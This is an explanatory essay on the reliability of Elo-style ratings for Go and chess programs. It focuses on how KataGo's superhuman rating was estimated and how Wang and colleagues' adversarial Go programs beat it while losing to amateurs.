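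The first link is partly a judgement. Wang and colleagues assume that ELF would win 90% of games against the best human, and they concede that the statistics don't fully justify this. If ELF had the same chance of winning every game, its 20 wins in 20 games against four players establish with 95% confidence that it would win at least 83% against them. That is a gap of at least 277 points, and a perfect record sets no upper limit. But the four players ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world at the time, and only five of the games were against the one who later became number one. Those five wins alone show only that ELF's true win rate against that player is probably above 48%. If the gap were 277 points instead of 400, every later rating in the chain would fall by 123 points.

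The link between original KataGo and Latest without search is estimated from 3,200 games, of which the weaker side won only 27. The Elo formula converts this score to a gap of 828 points, close to the 823 in the appendix. From chance alone, the true gap could be anywhere from about 760 to 900 points, and ten more wins for the weaker side would have reduced the estimate by 55. The previous link was extrapolated rather than measured in a match. Wang and colleagues observed that KataGo's rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of visits doubles, and they extended this pattern from 1,600 visits to 80,000. In place of the original network, they used a published one that KataGo's developer considered comparable.

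"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" states that its analysis "critically assumes the transitivity of Elo at high levels of play". Adding up rating gaps also requires the gaps to be additive. The paper's main result is a failure of transitivity, because its adversary beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs. A chain that ran through this adversary would put KataGo below those amateurs.

The 2738 rating for KataGo's Latest without search depends heavily on what a point between programs is worth, while the 4500 rating for Latest at 512 visits depends mostly on the anchor. The chain reaches 2738 by going down 1,657 points from the strongest players, a drop measured entirely in games between programs, and then goes back up by a similar amount to reach 4500. If a point between programs were worth only 0.8 of a point between people, the rating without search would rise to about 3040. The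 rating at 512 visits would fall only to about 4450, because the errors on the way down and up nearly cancel.

Wang and colleagues had two other ways to estimate the strength of the searchless network. On KGS, an online Go server, bots running a slightly earlier version without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among people who were in or near the European top 100. This compares the bots directly with humans, but people concentrate less online than in tournaments, some cheat by consulting a program, and anyone can play a bot repeatedly until they learn how to beat it. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, also had a published rating of 3055 without search, on a scale that also came from human results. Wang and colleagues expect KataGo's network to be at least as strong, so 2738 may be too low by a few hundred points. All three estimates still put it at or near professional level.

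### One program, three ratings

The same appendix contains a case in which the choice of anchor changes the conclusion. Another research team had trained an attack against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the replica was superhuman when it searched 800 positions per move. It was proprietary and had never played KataGo or any person, but it had ratings relative to two much weaker open-source programs, GnuGo and Pachi, whose ranks among amateurs on KGS were roughly known.

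| Anchor | Anchor's human rank | Replica's lead over the anchor | Replica's rating | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 search steps | 2 dan | 1,868 | 3813 | Just below the best human |
| Pachi, 100,000 search steps | At most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3419 | Top 100 |
| GnuGo, level 10 | 10 to 11 kyu | 2,099 | 3174 | Top 300 |

Each calculation starts from the anchor's amateur rank, adds the replica's lead, and converts the result to the Go Ratings scale through a European professional who has a rating on both lists. The estimates differ by up to 639 points because the gaps between the anchors are different when measured by human rank than when measured by the programs' results. The weaker version of Pachi is about 870 Elo points stronger than GnuGo by human rank, but 231 points stronger by the programs' results. Between the two versions of Pachi, human rank gives the smaller gap, about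 244 points compared with 638 by the programs' results. Multiplying the whole machine scale by a single factor would therefore not make the three estimates agree.

A fourth route links the replica to Lee Sedol, the Korean champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, through several versions of AlphaGo. It puts the replica about 30 points above him. The only human link is AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee, a result compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. The route also treats that match, which gave each player two hours of thinking time, as if each had one second per move. Wang and colleagues note that programs gain steadily from extra time and that people are unlikely to do the same.

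### Two tests with chess programs

The KataGo and AlphaZero chains connect players who never met, so nobody can compare the calculated gap between them with the result of an actual match. Two chess reports from October 2026 allow this comparison, and both use the Stockfish setting that limits its strength to a target rating. At reduced strength, Stockfish considers several moves at a shallow depth and applies a random bias that can favour a weaker one.

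Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, wanted to compare chess openings at different levels of play. As a check, they played three settings of Stockfish 15.1, with target ratings of 1350, 2000 and 2500, against one another at 10 milliseconds per move.

| Match | Games | Stronger setting's score | Gap in play | Gap between targets |
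|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 against 1350 | 200 | 100% | No upper limit | 650 |
| 2500 against 2000 | 200 | 93.8% | 470 | 500 |
| 2500 against 1350 | 400 | 93.9% | 474 | 1,150 |

A chain through the 2000 setting gives a far larger gap between the strongest and weakest settings than their direct match does. The smallest gap compatible with 200 wins in 200 games is about 690 points, and adding the 470 points from the other link makes 1,160. The direct match gave a gap of 474 points, with a 95% range of 417 to 555. The strongest setting beat the 2000 setting easily but did worse than it against the weakest.

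The 2500 setting lost 18 of its 400 games against the weakest setting, all by checkmate. Those losses were mostly long, averaging 155 half-moves. The match as a whole averaged 116 half-moves per game, compared with 74 when the 2000 setting faced the same opponent. Flick and colleagues suggest that random move selection may do more damage in long games, though they can't confirm this from their data. If they are right, these accidental losses affect the results of lopsided matches much more than even ones. They conclude that the settings are in the right order but that the gaps between them are not calibrated on one scale. The time limit also matters, since Stockfish's developers set the target ratings using games with much longer limits.

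The second report, *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), describes a neural network that plays chess in a style requested in plain language. To compare it with other programs, Badanin had each play Stockfish 17.1 at a target rating of 2000 and calculated a rating from the score. Badanin states that the result is "not a FIDE or Lichess rating". The highest rating was 3009, for Matilda, a program that takes candidate moves from a network trained on human games and uses Stockfish to choose among them. A rating of 3009 corresponds to losing about 3 points in 1,000 games against the 2000-rated Stockfish.

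Matilda also played 1,000 games against each of three CHSM8 models that had ratings from the same anchor. The Elo formula then gives four routes to a rating for Matilda:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Matilda's score | Matilda's rating by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, target 2000 | 2000 | 99.7% | 3009 |
| CHSM8 trained on Magnus Carlsen's games | 1903 | 98.4% | 2619 |
| CHSM8, first version | 1837 | 98.1% | 2522 |
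| CHSM8 trained on strong players' games | 1890 | 95.9% | 2438 |

Badanin fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all 64,746 games between the 20 players, with Stockfish fixed at 2000, which gave Matilda a rating of 2674, give or take 39. This is 335 points below its rating from the anchor alone and outside the anchor-based range of 2906 to 3287. The quoted error of 39 is also too small, as Badanin acknowledges, because one number per program can't describe these results. The results include a loop in which Otter, a program that imitates human play, narrowly beat the limited Stockfish, Stockfish beat the CHSM8 model trained on strong players' games, and CHSM8 beat Otter, scoring 56.1%.

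Limited Stockfish is a convenient anchor because anyone can download it, and it is weak enough to lose. But a score against it measures how well a program handles one engine that mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes. A program that punishes such mistakes especially well gets a rating that may overstate its strength against other opponents. The target rating is also not a human rating. Kaufman notes in *elo ratings in stockfish* that the settings follow the scale of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which come from games between engines.

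### How engine lists lost touch with human ratings

The chess lists were once calibrated against people. The SSDF set the level of its list using several hundred tournament games between computers and people. In the mid-1990s it firmly believed that a program would end up near its listed rating if it played enough Swedish opponents, and it saw support for this in the results of the Aegon tournament, a yearly event in the Netherlands where people played against programs. The list was tied only to Swedish ratings, however, and the SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength.

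The SSDF had to lower its ratings repeatedly. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totalling about 180 points, and another of 100 points in 2000, because the top programs were rated too high compared with people. Shortly before the last reduction, the program Chess Tiger was rated 2696. Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, observed that only 11 people had a higher rating on FIDE's list and asked whether this could be correct. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt replied that monkeys who played only other monkeys could also reach 2800. Laight answered that the SSDF's pool included games against people.

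That answer has become less convincing as the programs have improved. *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2020-07-11* (2020) covers 153,481 games by 391 computers, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that its leader, Lc0, became the first program rated above 3600. No person can now test that part of the scale, so its distance from human ratings depends on a long series of games between machines. The SSDF said from the start that its list "only accurately represents the outcome for machines playing against each other".

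CCRL, founded by volunteers in 2005, rates programs from their games against each other. Its blitz list (CCRL, 2026) uses nearly two million games by 2,782 programs and ranks Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792. In *CCRL scaling versus human player*, an online discussion of how to convert the list to FIDE ratings, xr_a_y asked strong human players to play mid-range engines, since new games against people would be the only direct evidence. A reply recommended using ratings from the 1980s and 1990s, when machines still entered human tournaments.

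While people could still compete with programs, games against people sometimes changed a program's rating considerably. Before August 2003, Sonas had no games between the program Brutus and people with FIDE ratings, and ranked it fifth among programs, between 2630 and 2690. After Brutus scored 9 out of 11 in a grandmaster tournament in Germany, he moved it to second, at 2730 to 2740. He found that a game against a person was twice as useful as a game against a computer for estimating a program's strength.

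Sonas also found early evidence that a single rating could not describe programs' results against people. The strongest programs did worse than expected against players more than 100 points below them, and better than expected against players above 2600. A program that met only elite grandmasters would therefore get a higher human rating than if it played in weaker tournaments. He thought this might have exaggerated the lead of the top program, Junior, over Shredder, because Junior's human opponents had been almost 300 points stronger on average.

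With direct games so scarce, some analysts have used a machine in place of the human. In *Humanized Engine Rating List* (2021), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess engines, estimated how various programs would perform against people with FIDE ratings from 2200 to 2900. He had each program play 200 games against a version of Lc0 that examined only about ten positions per second, which he considered a good stand-in for a top human player. The slow Lc0 may play more like a human than full-strength Stockfish does, but the method adds a link that only games with people could check.

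### How draws and openings change the scale

Top engines draw almost all their games from a normal starting position, and draws pull every score towards 50%. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing victory. The score of 58.5% corresponds to a rating gap of only 60 points. Without the draws, the gap would have been about 390 points.

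CCRL's blitz games, which start from a general collection of openings, end in draws 45.9% of the time. Organisers can reduce the number of draws by choosing starting positions that give one side a clear advantage. The better engine then wins more often with the good side and loses less often with the bad one, so the rating gap grows although neither engine has changed. The Stockfish developers therefore regard the openings, along with the pool of opponents, as an important factor in any calculated gap.

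Engine lists may also exaggerate rating gaps because most of them assign openings at random. In human chess, a weaker player often chooses a quiet opening in the hope of a draw. Kaufman, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, suggests that engines' inability to do this is the main reason the gaps between them are larger on engine lists than they would be on the human scale. His explanation fits Berg's finding that favourites do better than the Elo formula predicts among engines, and worse among people. Faster games can also stretch a scale, since they produce fewer draws. In a discussion of Ferdy's *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, Kaufman thought this could explain why a gap of 5 points on FIDE's scale corresponds to about 6 on Lichess's blitz scale.

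The ratings also depend on the software that calculates them. CCRL and another engine list, CEGT, agree for programs near 3500. But for engines around strong-amateur level (2100 to 2400), CCRL's ratings are 200 to 250 points higher, according to Kaufman in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* He attributes the difference to the lists' fitting programs, BayesElo and Ordo. BayesElo has a setting for how common draws are. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, Kaufman quotes a contributor who said in 2023 that CCRL's values for this setting came from blitz games more than ten years earlier, and that their derivation was "lost in time". Kaufman expected new values to spread the ratings out considerably.

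So the scale can be stretched in one range and compressed in another. Converting a rating of 3792 to a human scale would require correcting for the openings, the share of draws and the fitting method at every level in between, and there are no games between people and the engines near the top to check the result.

### When the order is enough

Many uses of a rating require only the order. When results are transitive, a chain of wins puts the players in the right order whatever the distances between them. The two chess tests partly support this defence. All three Stockfish settings beat the ones below them, even though the gaps were inconsistent with one another. In the CHSM8 report, the seven strongest programs kept the same order when Badanin, who considers the ranking more reliable than the numbers, replaced the single anchor with a fit to all games. The order changed lower down, where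 programs were closer. Otter fell from 8th to 11th place, and Maia-2, another imitator of human play, rose from 19th to 14th.

The order of strength alone is good evidence that KataGo is superhuman when it searches a great deal. ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits, beat every professional it played. The original KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF's final version, Latest is stronger than the original, and each network improves with more visits. Latest at 80,000 visits or more should therefore beat top professionals in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues' strongest victims used ten million visits, so the claim that they were superhuman by the usual standard doesn't depend on the uncertain rating gaps.

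At 512 visits, the order of the ratings alone does not support the claim, because ELF had more than 150 times as many visits when it beat the professionals. The claim then depends on the size of the rating differences, but it has a margin of 655 points. Neither the lower bound from ELF's 20 wins nor the chance error in the 27 wins comes close to eliminating that margin. Errors as large as those in the AlphaZero estimates would nearly eliminate it, although the AlphaZero chain started from amateur-level programs and crossed much larger gaps in a single step.

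Without search, KataGo ranks below a player in the chain that ranks below another, and this order doesn't show whether KataGo is stronger or weaker than a particular professional. Its rating of 2738 comes entirely from the rating gaps between players, as do the AlphaZero replica's three ratings. The replica's highest estimate was 32 points below the top human and its lowest was 671 below, so whether it counted as nearly superhuman depended on which weak program the researchers used as the anchor.

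## A weak Go player that beats a superhuman program

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues announced a program that won almost all its games against KataGo but lost to a beginner. Their first attack depended on how computers score a finished game and worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Later versions of their paper added the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of KataGo's stones and wins even at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest Go program anyone could download, and because every opponent in Go is trying to win, a program that plays well on average should also be hard to attack.

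### What the attacker may do

The adversary plays by the normal rules and can't interfere with KataGo's search. Its advantage comes from preparation. It may give KataGo's neural network any position and see the moves the network proposes and the winning chances it estimates, but it may not look at the network's internal weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can query the network in the same way. The network is also fixed, so KataGo doesn't learn from its defeats.

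Beating KataGo would prove little if the winner were simply a better Go program, because ratings predict that kind of result well. Someone with enough computers could produce such a program by training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for non-transitive results. An adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats exploits a specific weakness and isn't better at Go in general.

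### Training by games against the victim

The adversary learned from games against a frozen KataGo, whereas KataGo had learned by playing itself. It trained only on its own moves in those games, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its network was small and started with random weights. Evaluating a position with it takes about one forty-eighth of the computation that evaluating it with Latest takes.

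The adversary also needed a different kind of search. An ordinary search of this type builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. It repeatedly walks down the tree, and at each of its own turns it takes the move with the highest value of

average estimated result + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability that the network gives the move, N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, n is the number that follow this move, and α is a constant. The first part is larger for moves that have looked good so far, and the second is larger for plausible moves that the search has hardly examined. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search adds it. After the last visit, the program usually plays the move it has examined most.

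When the adversary's search reaches KataGo's turn, it queries KataGo's network and draws a reply at random according to the probabilities the network gives. This lets the adversary plan against the moves KataGo is likely to play, including the bad ones. An ordinary search would use the adversary's own network on those turns and pick the moves that look worst for the adversary. That in effect assumes the opponent judges positions as the adversary does, which suits a program playing its own copy but would mislead a weak program facing KataGo.

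This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more exact version runs a complete KataGo search for every simulated reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a KataGo using 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits per move. Wang and colleagues used the less exact version for their main results.

A network with random weights loses every game against a strong KataGo, which makes it hard to learn how to win. Wang and colleagues could start with weaker opponents because the KataGo project has published its old networks. For the cyclic attack, they first trained the adversary against a tiny early network and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games, until it was playing Latest without search. They then raised Latest's visits in stages from 2 to 131,072, and required the adversary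 to win 75% of its games before most of these increases. The series had 28 steps.

### The passing trick

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against Latest playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train Latest.

The adversary wins by claiming one corner, leaving the rest of the board to KataGo and scattering a few weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture those stones, but it passes first. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, an empty region that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so the stray stones cancel most of KataGo's territory while the adversary keeps its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo's last move in every game, its network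 estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before losing by about 86.

Go players objected to this result in the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. Human players agree on which stones are dead before counting the score, and would have scored these games as wins for KataGo. One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules as the adversary, so its network had failed at something its training covered. According to the paper, the researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to people.

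That is a fair answer if the question is whether KataGo's network has weaknesses. It is less convincing as an argument about human ratings, which come from games scored the way humans score them. KataGo without search is also only about as strong as a professional. Under the computer rules, a script that placed random stones along the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against it. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and by 32 visits it had stopped winning. The passing trick is therefore weak evidence against the claim that KataGo with search is superhuman.

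Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The patched version was almost as strong as the original, scoring 46% against it, and won all 1,600 games against the adversary in one test. The team began training a new adversary against the patched KataGo. One of the researchers recalls, in the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, that they came to doubt whether the method could beat the patched version and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

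### The cyclic attack

The new adversary took 2,223 processor-days to train, 14% of the computation for Latest. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final version used 600 visits per move in these matches:

| Victim | Victim's visits | Games | Adversary's score | Adversary's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
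| Latest, patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% | No upper limit |
| Latest, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 539 |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
| Latest | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| Latest | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

The patch introduced a new weakness. In some positions both players should leave an area alone, but the patched KataGo, unable to pass, plays there and loses its stones. The adversary did slightly better against the unpatched program, so it was not relying on this weakness.

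The adversary played only 50 games at ten million visits, so its true score could be between about 58% and 84%, which still makes it the favourite. With that many visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits when it beat the four professionals.

More search does help KataGo against the adversary, but much less than it helps against normal opponents. In the chain of comparisons that Wang and colleagues used to rate KataGo, the original network gained about 150 points with each doubling of its visits. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million takes about 11 doublings, so on that pattern KataGo should have gained some 1,700 points. The adversary's lead fell by about 460. (The pattern may flatten at such high settings, and running the search on 1,024 parallel threads, as the researchers did to finish the games, costs some strength.)

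### How KataGo loses a ring

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a 6-dan amateur, explains a typical game on the *Game analysis* page of the project's website. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and an earlier version of the adversary played White.

White's moves were poor from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%, and Pelrine thinks a strong human would also have had a large advantage from there. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, meaning it could not escape capture. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges, so Black took the centre.

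At move 74, White began to use its dead stones as the core of a trap. Black had to surround them to keep them dead, and over the next hundred moves or so, Black's surrounding stones formed a loop. Meanwhile, White built a wall around the outside, leaving the loop between White's inner group and outer wall with fewer and fewer liberties.

Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine suggests that someone who had been playing for only a few months might have found such a move, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 the ring was lost. The game went on for another 109 moves, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

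KataGo's estimated chance of winning such games is badly wrong until very late. It typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, KataGo had 4,096 visits and lost its ring at move 273. Its estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped for good at move 272.

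David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point receives information only from nearby points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. This counts each liberty once if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the partial counts can keep circling and add the same liberties again, so a group that is about to die looks very safe. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Training did little to teach the network such a method, because large rings whose survival is in doubt are rare. Wu estimates that they arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

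Wu was more than 70% confident in the gist of this account. The essay's author doubted that it fully explained the problem, since KataGo solves other problems with similar shared liberties. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring, and that breaking the ring in a problem position usually removes the misjudgement even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues found the same in their own tests. In one real position, they changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This affected the score by at most one point and did not change the best next moves, but it dramatically changed many KataGo networks' evaluations.

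A deep enough search can sometimes make up for the network's error. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary that later trained against deeper searches learned to set the trap earlier, so the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, up from 6.4. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to this stronger adversary with a million visits. When they gave KataGo a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

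### The adversary against people

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played two games against the cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. Two wins in two games are weak evidence, but the researchers also put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where anyone could play it. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, the level of someone fairly new to the game.

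The adversary was handicapped in these games because its search modelled each person as KataGo without search. A better model of human play might have improved its results, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, since the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo. The adversary did far worse against its first victim, a tiny early network, than against Latest, a much stronger player. The early network seems to escape the trap by luck rather than by detecting it. It makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them save the group.

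Against a person, the adversary gives up most of the board to set a trap that the person can see. It also doesn't close the trap reliably. Pelrine studied ten games that the adversary lost, and in four of them it could have captured KataGo's ring immediately or on its next turn but didn't. In some of these, it had predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, because it modeled KataGo as playing without search. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced Go player, noticed that the adversary often loses a winning position several times before it wins. KataGo rarely punishes these mistakes, so the adversary never learned to avoid them.

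### Other programs, and people who learned the attack

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary on two other strong programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it often mispredicted the moves of these opponents. The scores are low, but still far too high for a 17-kyu player. ELF at the setting used here is stronger than any human. Tony Wang pointed out in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who scored 3.5% against the top-ranked human would be rated around 3250 and rank among the best 250 in the world.

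The commenter who described the adversary's blunders thinks its low scores reflect how closely it had adapted to KataGo's habits. Leela Zero and ELF misjudge the same final positions, but they choose different moves on the way there and sometimes escape the trap without detecting it. Human players who use the attack have memorised fewer tricks for steering a particular program. But the commenter thinks their methods transfer better between programs and give the program fewer chances to recover once the human is winning.

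Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. His method had four parts:

1. Build a small group in the program's area and let the program surround it.
2. Surround the program's ring in turn, loosely enough not to force a defence.
3. Reduce the ring's liberties until it can't escape.
4. Secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

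Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo set up by someone else and the strongest bot available there. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start and won each time. Wang and colleagues judge that a human professional with a nine-stone start would beat anyone, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack successfully against the strong programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

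Pelrine is an experienced player, and the attack takes skill to carry out, but he ranks well below professionals. A European 6 dan would be at about 2500 on the Go Ratings scale, some 2,000 points below Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo with only 512 visits. Learning the attack took him from almost no chance against such programs to winning nearly every game against a top bot. It can't have improved his results against people much, because they would save the ring. No single rating could describe both his old strength against people and his new strength against KataGo.

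Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the human deserves credit for such a win. One objected that a computer had found the weakness using a lot of processing power, and that someone who prepared for Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case. The essay's author replied that chess players have long prepared with computers, and that Pelrine still had to understand the idea and apply it to new positions. The dispute doesn't affect ratings, because the formula uses only the result. But people who call a program stronger than any human may mean humans without that kind of help.

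### What the ratings would have predicted

The adversary's score of 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits means odds of 36 to 1, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 623 points. Its results against people suggest a very different gap. The Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* explains that European ratings give an average 6-kyu player 1500 points and add 100 points per rank. A player of 17 kyu therefore has about 400. The European system has its own formula for the expected score of player A against player B, where G_A and G_B are their ratings:

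E_A = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − G_A) / (3300 − G_B))^7)

Europe's top professional was rated 2830 at the time. The formula gives a 17-kyu player an expected score of about 1 in 340,000 against that professional, equivalent to a gap of 2,213 Elo points. KataGo at 4,096 visits is much stronger than the professional, so the adversary's expected score against it must be even lower. If KataGo's rating at 4,096 visits is at least 4500, the estimate for 512 visits, the gap between it and the adversary is at least about 3,700 points.

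Conversions over such distances are unreliable, as the AlphaZero replica's three ratings showed, but no plausible error would explain the failed prediction here. A gap above 2,000 points implies that the weaker player will score below 1 in 100,000, but the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games. Even if KataGo were only as strong as the European professional, the conversion would have to be wrong by more than 2,800 points to match that result.

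Adding an amateur to the comparison completes the loop. Suppose the amateur is ranked 10 kyu, which under the European formula gives an 87% chance of beating a 17-kyu player.

| Pairing | Basis | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary over KataGo, 4,096 visits | 973 wins in 1,000 games | 623 |
| KataGo over the amateur | Ratings; KataGo taken as 4500 | About 3,400 |
| Amateur over the adversary | Difference of seven ranks | About 340 |

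The three leads sum to about 4,360 Elo points. If the results were additive, they would sum to zero, because the chain ends at the player it started from. In a round robin with the same number of games per pairing, each player would win about half its games, and the Bradley–Terry fit would rate all three within about 50 Elo points of each other. It would then predict a nearly even game between KataGo and a 10-kyu amateur.

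### What is left of the spinning top

The spinning-top hypothesis holds that non-transitivity fades as players improve. Wang and colleagues took it to imply that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. But their loop includes both KataGo, one of the best Go players in the world, and an amateur fairly new to the game. For Go, this rules out the strict form of the hypothesis, in which every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. Nash clustering, the measure Czarnecki and colleagues used to detect loops, would put KataGo, the adversary and the 10-kyu amateur in a single cluster if they were the only players.

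The adversary is weaker evidence against the looser form, which concerns how many loops there are at each level. One adversary found by a long, directed search can't show that loops are common near the top. Most players who try to beat everyone will never resemble it. If a human professional were added to the pool, the amateur would drop out of the top cluster, because the professional also beats the adversary and does better against everyone else. The adversary would stay, because it is the only player in the pool that beats KataGo.

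The attack also shows that KataGo falls short of perfect play, since a perfect player would never lose the ring. Almost none of KataGo's opponents had tested it on this point, so its rating did not reflect the weakness. The spinning top may be as narrow at the top as the hypothesis claims, but KataGo may be further below that point than its results against people suggested.

The rating still predicts ordinary games almost as well. Suppose dangerous rings arise in one game in a thousand, the upper end of Wu's estimate, and KataGo loses every such game. KataGo at 512 visits should beat the best human 97.7% of the time. Its win rate would drop by a tenth of a percentage point, and its measured lead would shrink from 655 points to about 647. No tournament would be long enough to detect this change. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did, although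 many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for practice and analysis.

The rating therefore still predicts results well in games against people who don't know the trick. It has stayed unreliable against those who do, even though Wu has been training KataGo on ring positions since December 2022. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that a new version of the cyclic attack won 56% of its games against a May 2024 KataGo network with 65,536 visits.

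## Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo's rating predicts its ordinary games well and its games against the cyclic adversary very badly. This is possible because a rating averages results over many opponents, and the adversary is only one. Under Premise 3, a good average also means good results against any particular opponent. Game theory has a separate measure of worst-case strength, which is how a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Before anyone attacked KataGo, researchers had found poker and Go programs that did well on average and badly on this measure.

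### Best response and exploitability

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy gives the probability of every move in every situation a player could face. Against any fixed strategy b, some other strategy does best on average, and game theorists call it a best response to b. If u(a, b) is the average score of a against b, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw, then

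exploitability of b = (highest u(a, b) that any strategy a can reach) − 0.5

The 0.5 is the highest average score anyone can get against a perfect player when the two take each side equally often. Exploitability therefore ranges from zero, for a perfect player, to 0.5, for a player who loses every game to a best response.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who always plays paper scores r + p/2, which is (r − s)/2 more than an even score. Similarly, always playing scissors gains (p − r)/2 and always playing rock gains (s − p)/2. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three gains. It is zero for a player who mixes the three moves equally, 0.05 for one who plays rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, and 0.5 for one who always plays rock.

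If the player who always plays rock faces 98 players who always play scissors and one who always plays paper, it scores 98 out of 99, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about 800 points over the average opponent. A player who mixes the three moves equally would score about 50% against the same opponents. Yet the rock player loses every game to the paper player, while no opponent can gain an edge over the equal mix.

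A player's average score says more about its results against one opponent when that opponent plays a larger share of the games. If the player's average is S and the opponent plays a share w of the games, the player must score at least 1 − (1 − S)/w against that opponent. An average of 99% therefore guarantees 90% against an opponent who plays a tenth of the games, 50% against one who plays a fiftieth, and nothing against one who plays a hundredth or less. The cyclic adversary played none of the games used to calculate KataGo's rating, so the rating guaranteed nothing about KataGo's score against it.

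### What a trained adversary can prove

Computing an exact best response requires working through every situation that could arise. Researchers can do this for the simplest form of two-player Texas hold'em poker, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) put the no-limit form at around 10^160 and Go at about 10^170, both too large for an exact calculation. They instead train an adversary against a frozen version of the player under test. The frozen player acts as a fixed part of the environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary one-player learning problem.

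A best response would score at least as well as the adversary, so the adversary's score is a lower bound on exploitability. An adversary's failure proves little, because a better adversary may exist. A score below 50% also proves nothing about exploitability, since a perfect player would average at least 50% against anyone, but it can still contradict a rating. If an adversary that loses to beginners wins 40% of its games against a program rated thousands of points higher, the ratings have failed to predict the result, even though the program is still the favourite.

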